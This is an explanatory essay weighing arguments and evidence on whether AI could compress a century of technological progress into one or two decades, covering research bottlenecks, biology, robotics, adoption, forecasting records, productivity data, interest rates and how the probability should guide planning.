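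A commentary on the forum LessWrong suggests that AI systems able to share memories directly would mostly solve the coordination problem, leaving the need to run some experiments in sequence as the main limit. It quotes a proposal from the full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, to measure that limit by studying past improvements to NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Separate teams could have found the improvements at the same time if they work independently, but improvements that work only in combination with earlier ones probably had to come in sequence. Another test would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Trammell writes that researchers have barely studied the question, so nobody can yet say whether the limit would start to matter at a twofold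 speed-up or a hundredfold one.

### Many small obstacles

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author on the explosive growth paper discussed earlier, put probabilities on this disagreement in *The Great Inflection* (2023). They asked how likely growth would be to reach at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade if AI could do most or all of the tasks people now do. Clancy said 10% to 20%, and Besiroglu said 65%.

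These figures are for an event unusually close to a century of progress in a decade. As Clancy notes, ten years of 20% growth in income per person amounts to about 90 years of growth at the usual 2%. Both figures give the chance of a speed-up if such AI arrives. Besiroglu thought it about 80% likely to arrive this century, which makes his overall chance 52%. Combining the same 80% with Clancy's figures gives 8% to 16%.

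Clancy's argument starts from the fact that a century of automation did not accelerate growth. Suppose new technology depends on a huge number of tasks, all of them necessary, and each takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people they replace can move to the remaining tasks. This offsets the extra work, and growth stays at 2%. In this model, growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or reaches every task.

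Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to redesign the surrounding work every time. AI could take over many tasks at once, and investors could increase the supply of AI workers by paying for more chips. Even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold. Under the formula for the maximum speed-up, a tenfold rise requires a σ of roughly 0.4 and a hundredfold rise roughly 0.7. The tenfold rise is plausible if the whole economy resembles the median research field, where σ is 0.5, but a hundredfold rise would need much easier substitution.

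Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" rather than one decisive obstacle. Robots may lag behind software. Some jobs leave no written record for AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them at the pace of a human apprentice. Crops take a season to grow. People pay to see human musicians and athletes, and may insist on human judges. Builders need planning permission, and doctors and plumbers need licenses. Some of the new intelligence would also go into contests that produce no overall gain, such as rival advertising campaigns or fights over patents.

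Besiroglu replied in most detail to the objection that experiments take time. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one rocket a year and learning from each explosion. This would waste rockets, but a much richer economy could afford it. Better experimental design and simulation would further reduce the number of rounds of testing. Scarce materials worried him less. He argued that a material would limit growth only if it were vital, had no substitute even with advanced technology, and were so rare that great efforts could not raise its supply tenfold.

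Launching more rockets at once would reduce the number of rounds of testing, but probably never to just one. If engineers have ten independent choices to make, with two options each, they could in principle test all 1,024 combinations at once. But they can't test a fix for a fault that nobody has discovered.

Clancy answered that many of these replies were speculative, and that the obstacles would add up even if none was decisive. Sectors that avoided them would produce cheaper output and shrink as a share of the economy, as in the Baumol effect. He also distrusted economic models applied so far outside the conditions they were built for. If pure reasoning can't reliably predict a transformed economy, he suggested, perhaps a machine that is very good at reasoning will change the world less than people expect.

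Besiroglu ended by calling anything from 25% to 75% reasonable, which comes close to the top of Clancy's range. The choice of estimate still makes a large difference to the overall probability. In the cautious illustrations earlier, which assume a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and an 80% chance of no interruption, the overall probability is 2.4% if the chance of a speed-up is 15%, and about 10% if it is 65%.

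### A century of biology

Biology is a hard test for proponents, because so many of its experiments involve waiting. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before running Anthropic, rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. He proposes that people ask how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and lists five things that limit its value:

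- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware take time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Intelligence can't always make up for measurements that nobody has taken.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harm slow many things down.
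- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Most of these limits weaken with time. AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help governments improve the rules for trials. Amodei therefore expects physical and social limits to slow AI heavily at first, then less and less as it finds ways around them.

Dario Amodei predicts that "powerful AI" would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. He means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His prediction implies that progress would be five to 20 times faster. A century of progress in a decade or two requires a speed-up of five to ten times, which is within his range, but his prediction covers only biology and medicine.

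Amodei bases the prediction on how biology has advanced. Arguably, more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

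The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to pick out the one curiosity that proved useful only in hindsight. AI researchers would also have to test many others that lead nowhere. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half keeps its old pace, biology speeds up 5.5-fold. A decade would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching the top requires the rest of biology to follow quickly from the discoveries, which he expects.

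He is "very skeptical" of a hundred years of progress in biology in a single year. He argues that experiments and new instruments take a minimum time, that researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times, and that too much would have to go right at the first attempt. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because AI could run huge numbers of projects in parallel. That is hard to reconcile with his argument about minimum times and repetitions unless later discoveries depend very little on earlier ones.

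Clinical trials are the most familiar delay. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a few extra months of life takes a huge study. A drug with a dramatic effect would need a smaller trial. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an avoidable delay in the US, where a key meeting about the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

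If a new drug took one year to develop instead of about ten, a decade would allow ten successive generations of drugs, as many as a century does now. But COVID-19 vaccines could be developed and tested unusually quickly because the disease was spreading so widely that volunteers in the comparison group soon caught it, and because scientists had been working on mRNA for decades. A drug that prevents dementia might take years to show any benefit, even if it works well. For aging, Amodei says researchers would need reliable biological markers to measure a drug's effect without waiting for people to grow old. They would also have to confirm that the markers predict longer life, which takes time.

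Amodei has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI, and he calls his figures guesses. He makes no comparable estimate for technology as a whole.

### How fast could equipment grow?

If thinking can only partly replace experiments, a century of progress in a decade depends on building more laboratories, instruments and pilot plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, until robots are good enough, people will move into running experiments, perhaps directed by AI managers. This would help early on, but only until everyone suitable had moved. After that, robots would have to do the work and build more robots.

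They estimate how fast such an industry could grow. If an automated factory can build another in two years, and three quarters of all factories are building factories at any time, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years, or about 32% a year. At σ = 0.5, that is just fast enough for a century of progress in two decades, but far too slow for a century of progress in one decade. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months, so faster growth is possible.

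Their calculation for robots gives a more optimistic result. A robot that costs $100,000 and works almost around the clock could do the work of about five people on 40-hour weeks. If each person would have earned $50,000 a year, the robot's work is worth $250,000 a year, or $225,000 after electricity and upkeep, so the robot pays for itself in under six months. If owners spent all the proceeds on more robots, the number of robots could double about twice a year, which is much faster than the 90% annual growth needed for the ten-year version.

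That rate could not last at today's wages. Once robots were plentiful, competition would push down the price of their work, so each new robot would earn less. Mass production would also make robots cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if each doubling of total production lowered the price of robots by 20%, as it has for solar panels, the price would have fallen by 97.5% by the time factories were making a billion a year. Robots would keep paying for themselves as quickly only if their price fell at least as fast as their earnings.

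Both calculations also assume robots about as skillful as trained workers. General-purpose robots were not that skillful in March 2025, when the two authors wrote. They expected growth to start gradually, because people would have to build the first good robots. If that took five years of the decade, the remaining five would be too few at the growth rates above. A twenty-year timeline allows for such a delay.

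Robots would let us run more experiments at once, but they would not shorten experiments that take a fixed time. With a thousand times as many laboratories, we could test a thousand times as many drugs against aging, but the results would still take years. How much this slows overall progress depends on how much the fast-moving fields can raise the average, and on whether we measure progress by discoveries or by total factor productivity (TFP).

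### From invention to use

A new technology raises TFP only when people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They say that inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and businesses to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. They present this decades-long transformation as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

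A widely used AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the gap between a capability and a useful product. It did well in its developer's tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is useless as an early warning. People discover problems like this only when a product is in use, so adoption also limits how fast products improve. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives self-driving cars as another example, since developers needed decades of experience on real roads.

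The same slides use the electrification of factories to explain why adoption takes so long. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. At first, factory owners mostly replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so they gained little. They gained much more when they put a small motor in each machine, which let them arrange the floor around the flow of work. That required new buildings, new jobs and new ways of managing people, and American manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

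Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labor productivity by less than one percentage point. Those figures date from 2024, before AI agents could finish long tasks on their own, so they are weak evidence of how businesses would use AI that could replace a whole job. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, but an AI system that could do everything an employee does on a computer could start in the existing job.

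*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. This is a fair point, since a slow start is compatible with either view. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the speed limits they describe come mostly from outside AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they maintain that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, and that this would be true even if AI began to improve itself.

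In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) provide some evidence that spreading technology to more tasks is important. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. So better machines mattered mainly because people found more uses for them. The estimate is preliminary, and it depends on lists of automated tasks that they got by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

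In their forecasts, much depends on the last few tasks to be automated. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once machines can do the last tasks that people were slowing down. Even in this faster scenario, the acceleration takes more than three decades.

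Slow adoption would do less to hold back invention. Research accounts for only about 3% of the economy, so AI could transform research while most businesses carried on as before. If new technologies then spread as slowly as electric motors did, a decade might bring a century's worth of inventions but very little extra TFP. But inventors learn from technologies in use, and many need money from customers to develop the next version, so invention could not outpace adoption forever.

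Competition might shorten these delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that industry could grow explosively even if only a few countries dropped the rules that slow it, and that a country that waived them entirely would soon have most of the world's industry. Other countries would then have strong economic and military reasons to follow. But regulation and public fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, two of Amodei's examples, even though any country could have gained by moving faster. Besiroglu thinks AI would be harder to hold back because the gains would be much larger. The incentive to drop rules would be strongest for factories and data centers, which a country can build without other countries' consent. It would do less for medicine, because a country that approved drugs without trials would still have to find out which ones worked.

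## Which forecasts have held up, and what does current evidence show?

Nobody can yet check a forecast of a century of progress in a decade, but many narrower forecasts about AI can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks that anyone who took the company heads' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

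| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
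| Longest software tasks AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (medians of LEAP's three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers' median in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The task-length forecast went out of date fastest. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record task length was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model reached the range of the panel's year-end forecasts three days before the survey closed.

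Todd has a personal stake in how these forecasts are judged. In March 2025 he published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also sits on the LEAP panel, so he was partly assessing his own forecasts, and he chose which ones to discuss. But he reports his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. His forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

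"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI scored a separate set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found the medians mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by about 13 percentage points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 on a cybersecurity test. Todd's figures come from a somewhat later period, when many people had expected progress to slow but it kept its pace.

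Some famous predictions were too early. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, has been among the more accurate forecasts, but events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as it described. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scoreboard, counts four misses among the five prominent predictions it had settled by August. The misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that radiologists would become obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't tell us much about forecasters in general, but they fit Todd's finding about company leaders.

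The economist Tyler Cowen was much closer than Nate Silver in predicting when AI would match top human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Silver predicted in 2025 that it would take 10 to 15 years, while Cowen expected one or two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between AI agents and skilled people on its own test. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found almost no gap between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems, although four of the professionals beat every individual system.

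### How far should these misses move a skeptic?

The forecasting record supports earlier dates for capable AI, but it doesn't show that growth forecasts are too low. A forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will do mathematics and still be right about how slowly hospitals and factories change. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

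The skeptic in the earlier illustration gave a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, a 5% chance that a speed-up would follow and a 70% chance that nothing would interrupt it, for a total of 0.35%. Bayes' rule gives a way to update those figures:

1. The skeptic asks how likely the misses were in each kind of world. Suppose forecasters would underestimate AI this badly with 60% probability if AGI is coming by 2039, and with 20% probability if it isn't. The misses are then three times as likely in the first case.
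2. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039.
3. If the other two figures stay the same, the total becomes 25% × 5% × 70%, or about 0.9%.

The skeptic's estimate is now two and a half times what it was, but it is still below 1%. Even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2039 would raise it only to 3.5%. To go higher, the skeptic would have to change the 5% figure. Test scores give little reason to do that, because they would probably have risen just as fast even if slow experiments were holding everything back.

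The misses could matter more if the skeptic reached the 5% by the same habit that produced the bad forecasts, such as assuming that recent trends will soon return to normal. The 5% would then deserve less trust too, and doubling it to 10% would bring the total to about 1.8%.

The misses in the table are largely the same miss, so it would be a mistake to count each one separately. Five independent misses, each three times as likely if AGI is coming, would raise the 10% to 96%. Todd says he made many of his because he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast something in between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can climb. On a logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

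Revenue may be better evidence than test scores, because customers pay for work they can use. Erdil gives revenue more weight, and he had expected the leading companies to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year only by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic alone had revenue of about $65 billion a year by September 2026. By Erdil's standard, that is a reason to expect remote work to be automated sooner than he predicted.

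### Research output

AI's clearest contribution to research so far is in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

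These results count against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. Todd had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also cite Navier–Stokes as a sign that AI is speeding up research.

But mathematics is the most favorable field for AI, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof in far less time than it takes to run a clinical trial. Skeptics such as Clancy and Benjamin Jones mostly doubt that fast thinking would speed up everything else, and a mathematical proof can't show whether they are right.

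Protein design comes closer, because researchers have to make the protein and test it. RFdiffusion, a specialized AI model from the University of Washington, has designed proteins that attach to chosen targets in laboratory tests.

Designing a protein that attaches to its target is an early step in developing a drug. If design takes one year of a ten-year development program, making it instant gets the drug to patients only 11% faster. The gain would be larger if AI-designed drugs also failed less often in trials, but it is too early to know whether those designed with the latest models do.

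### Whole jobs

A job involves more than solving well-defined problems. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent initially did so on 2.5% of projects, but that figure is out of date because agents can now finish much longer tasks.

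The index is a better test of useful ability than an exam, because clients had paid for the work. But freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end. A researcher has to decide what is worth doing and may wait months to learn whether the choice was good. This may explain why the leading models did so much worse on work from Epoch AI's staff than on Epoch AI's tests.

### Productivity

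None of this has yet shown up clearly in the productivity statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts US TFP growth at 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% in 2024. A century of progress in two decades would need eight times the 2025 rate, and in one decade about 16 times. Growth has averaged 1.0% a year since 2019, above the 0.6% of 2007–2019 but below the 1.25% that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as normal.

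More recent figures show that output per hour of work rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. In manufacturing it fell slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a much higher annual rate of 4.9% for the third quarter alone, the fastest since 2020. But the bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%, and Quartz (2026) reported growth of only 0.3% in the first quarter.

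Labor productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025. Extra capital, such as equipment, contributed 0.9 percentage points of that and total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8, so a year of strong labor productivity growth is weak evidence of faster technological progress.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. They find that more businesses are using AI, though most still use it lightly or not at all. The AI boom is easier to see in investment and prices. Demand from data centers has made memory chips expensive enough to add to inflation. The researchers think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

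AI may already be changing parts of the economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that the information sector's productivity growth has been well above both its usual rate and the economy-wide rate since generative AI appeared. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause but doesn't prove it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) adds that companies increasingly mention AI when they tell investors about productivity gains, though executives have an incentive to do so while investors are enthusiastic about AI.

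Even a sector that made up 5% of the economy would add only half a percentage point to overall growth if its productivity grew ten points faster than usual.

Weak productivity growth so far should not change anyone's estimate much, because proponents and skeptics both expected roughly the figures we have. Proponents expect the great acceleration to come after AI can do nearly all research, which it can't yet do, and skeptics expect slow adoption.

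### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their behavior might reveal what they expect. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Both beliefs should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, yet long-term real rates were low. The paper concluded that either the technology was far off or investors were badly underestimating it.

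A standard formula expresses the idea:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ

Here ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption per person and δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, a common choice, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. Uncertainty about the future lowers the rate, because it encourages people to save.

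The formula makes the argument look stronger than it is for unlikely events. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that consumption will rise 19-fold, a century's worth of economic growth, before a 30-year bond matures. With γ at 2, a dollar would then be worth 1/361 as much to them, making the bond's payout almost worthless, so the bond should sell for about 10% less today. Spread over 30 years, that adds only 0.35 percentage points to its annual yield. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points, and a 2% chance less than 0.1.

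So even if the theory is correct, low interest rates are evidence only against a high probability. Many other things move rates by a third of a point, so nobody could detect a 10% chance of a century of progress in a decade from bond yields.

Estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tested whether AI was the reason by adding up the changes in four daily estimates during three-day windows around the releases of important AI models. The estimates fell in those windows by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, whereas they should have risen if investors were raising their growth forecasts because of AI. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the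 overall rise, and news about monetary policy explained none of it.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found a move in the same surprising direction. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

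In the simplest model, this means each release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. It is hard to see why good news about AI would do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might shift wealth toward shareholders, so the people who set the price of safe bonds would expect to be poorer. The winners might save most of their gains, partly in bonds. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but their data can't show what investors expect it to do.

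The result also depends on which models are included. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields *rose* by about 0.1 points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When Björkegren combined open and closed models, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

Theorists now also disagree about whether faster growth would raise or lower interest rates. A paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which households own different assets. Growth jumps from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Two decades of 11% growth would equal about 70 years of ordinary economic growth, so on this model low bond yields are compatible with something close to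 a century of progress in two decades.

Policymakers are also split. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who modestly raised his long-term estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates. Rates also respond to current spending as well as to expectations about the future. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that investment in data centers is pushing rates up, but weaker investment in housing has offset this effect for now.

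A skeptic can fairly point out that bond prices show no sign that investors expect an imminent boom. This argument was stronger in 2023, when economists had less reason to doubt that a boom would raise interest rates at all.

### What would change people's minds

Unusually, de Neufville has said plainly what changed his mind. He had thought language models were poor at producing insights near the edge of human knowledge, but then they began solving important open problems. Chow and colleagues also committed to a measurable prediction, since their argument implies that long-term real interest rates will rise when investors come to expect transformative AI. For most others, readers have to infer from the arguments which observations should matter.

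| Observation | Whose view it would weaken | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth above 3% a year for several years | Economists who expect modest effects | 0.8% in 2025 |
| Effective new drugs reaching patients in two or three years | Skeptics who stress slow experiments | AI-designed proteins attach to targets in the laboratory |
| AI doing nearly all remote work well, with little change in output | Proponents who expect automation to raise growth | None of six leading models did Epoch AI's staff work to the standard expected of an employee |
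| AI research output leveling off despite more chips and agents | Proponents who expect research effort to keep multiplying | Output still rising quickly in mathematics |

Annual TFP growth of 3% would be a big surprise to the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, whose median forecast was 2.5% even if AI progressed rapidly. But it would not confirm the proponents' forecast of a century of progress in a decade or two, because at 3% a year that much progress would take about 42 years. A single year of high growth would also be weak evidence, because TFP growth changed so much between 2024 and 2025.

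A stall in AI research output would be more informative if it came while companies were still adding computing power. If output leveled off because investors had stopped paying for chips, proponents could say that their forecast had not been fully tested. If companies ran ten times as many agents and got hardly any more discoveries, Trammell's worry about dividing up research would look justified. This pattern might not appear in mathematics even if it held in chemistry or medicine, because mathematicians can work on thousands of separate problems at once.

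Drug development would test the main disagreement most directly, because it depends both on reasoning, which AI could speed up, and on biological processes, which are slow. The best measure is the typical time from a drug's first design to its approval, across many diseases, for drugs that turn out to work. A single quick approval would not be enough, because regulators can hurry one drug through in an emergency, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. If the typical time fell from about ten years to two or three, it would suggest that research had escaped the limits skeptics describe. The proponents' case would weaken if AI produced thousands of promising molecules and approval still typically took about ten years, since better thinking would have made little difference.

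## How should the probability affect planning?

It will take years to learn from drug development who is right, and some decisions can't wait. Governments and companies have to plan while informed people still put the chance of a century of progress in a decade or two anywhere from under 1% to over 50%. They don't have to settle that disagreement before every decision, because some plans make sense across most of that range.

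A simple rule compares what a plan costs with what it can be expected to save. Preparing is worth it when:

probability of the event × loss that preparing avoids > cost of preparing

Preparing is worth the cost if the probability exceeds a threshold, which is the cost divided by the loss avoided. Suppose a government could spend $2 billion on an agency able to test dangerous new technologies within weeks. If a century of progress came in a decade, the agency would prevent $100 billion of damage. (These figures are invented.) The threshold is 2 ÷ 100, or 2%.

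In the earlier illustrations, the skeptic's probability was 0.35%, the two cautious ones were about 3% and 8%, and the proponent's was 51%. Everyone but the skeptic should want the agency, so for this decision it matters a lot whether the true figure is 0.35% or 3%, but not whether it is 8% or 51%.

The loss that preparation would avoid is usually much smaller than the total loss. If the damage would be $1 trillion and the agency could prevent a tenth of it, the threshold is 2%. If it could prevent only a hundredth, the threshold rises to 20%. So two people can agree about the probability and still disagree about whether to prepare, because one of them doubts that the preparations would work.

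### Plans that take years

Now suppose the agency takes eight years to staff and equip. Waiting until 2042 to start isn't safe, as the table shows, even though the expert panel's median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, is 2050. The table uses the panel's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% chance by 2050, along with a 50% chance that a speed-up follows and an 80% chance that nothing interrupts it. It also assumes that the speed-up starts as soon as AGI arrives, and that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year up to 2039.

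| Speed-up starts | Chance | Agency begun now | Agency begun in 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2034 | 5% | Not ready | Not ready |
| 2035–2039 | 3% | Ready | Not ready |
| 2040–2050 | 8% | Ready | Not ready |

An agency started now would be ready in time for 11 percentage points of that risk, while one started in 2042 would be ready for none of it. If being ready would avoid $100 billion of damage, starting now has an expected benefit of $11 billion, over five times the cost.

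Putting off a $2 billion expense for a year saves about $80 million in interest at 4%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance of learning during that year that the agency is unnecessary, waiting saves another $200 million on average. But the agency would be ready a year later, so waiting is better only if the chance of a speed-up starting in that extra year is below 0.28%. The cautious estimate of 8% by 2039 is about 0.6% a year, so the government should start now. Someone who accepts the skeptic's 0.35%, or about 0.03% a year, should prefer to wait.

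The table's top row supports the opposite conclusion. An eight-year plan would finish too late to help with a speed-up that starts in 2030. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 should be less interested in such plans than someone who expects it in 2040, and should look for measures that take only months.

*AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, argued that people's deadline should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the median year. A January 2026 restatement put the 10% date in 2026. The post is right to reject the median, but 10% is arbitrary. The agency's threshold is 2%, while a plan that costs half as much as it saves has a threshold of 50%. Commenters disputed whether experts agreed on a 10% chance within ten years, and one cited a survey that gave about 8% by 2032. The difference between 8% and 10% would matter only for a plan whose threshold fell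 between them.

### The case for preparing under uncertainty

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the useful preparation would waste little if no intelligence explosion happens and would be enormously valuable if one does. Anyone who waits for proof will start too late. The paper compares preparing early to buying home insurance, which has to be done before a fire starts.

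They argue that even if AI is about to become far more capable than people, we can leave only the later problems to it. Some problems will arrive before AI can help, and for others the chance to solve them will have passed by then. For example, the United States and China could each promise now to share power and wealth if they win the race to build superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to make the deal.

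| Task to start now | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| Rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize power | Whoever stands to gain will resist once they know who they are |
| Deciding what AI should do in unusual, high-stakes cases, such as a presidential order that may be unconstitutional | Early decisions could set the pattern for much more powerful AI |
| Letting civil servants use the best AI models | Procurement rules, security checks and training take time |
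| International rules on claiming resources in space | Countries may reach a major agreement by about 2027, and the last one has lasted nearly 60 years |
| Research on legal rights for digital minds | Almost nobody has worked out what such rights should be |

They would leave other work for later. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, because the early effort would matter only until then. They expect nanotechnology and technology that can change people's preferences to come late, so they think a few experts on these are enough for now.

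"Low-cost" describes some of their suggestions better than others. Letting officials use AI is cheap, but they also want data centers and chip production spread across democratic countries, and chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the point at which AI does 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening.

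Anthropic's figures show how much the choice of measure matters. AI's share of approved code is more than 80%, well past the 50% trigger, but the share of research work it did with only high-level supervision was 26% in August, about halfway to the trigger. A government that had adopted this trigger without choosing a measure would now be arguing about whether AI had reached it. The government would also need to have decided what to do once that happened.

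### False alarms, lost benefits and tiny probabilities

A government that prepares for an event with an 8% chance will usually see nothing happen, and people may then take later warnings less seriously. Suppose this harm is equivalent to losing $3 billion whenever the event doesn't come. The agency's threshold for preparing then rises from 2% to just under 5%. The forecaster who says 8% should still support preparing, but the one who says 3% no longer should.

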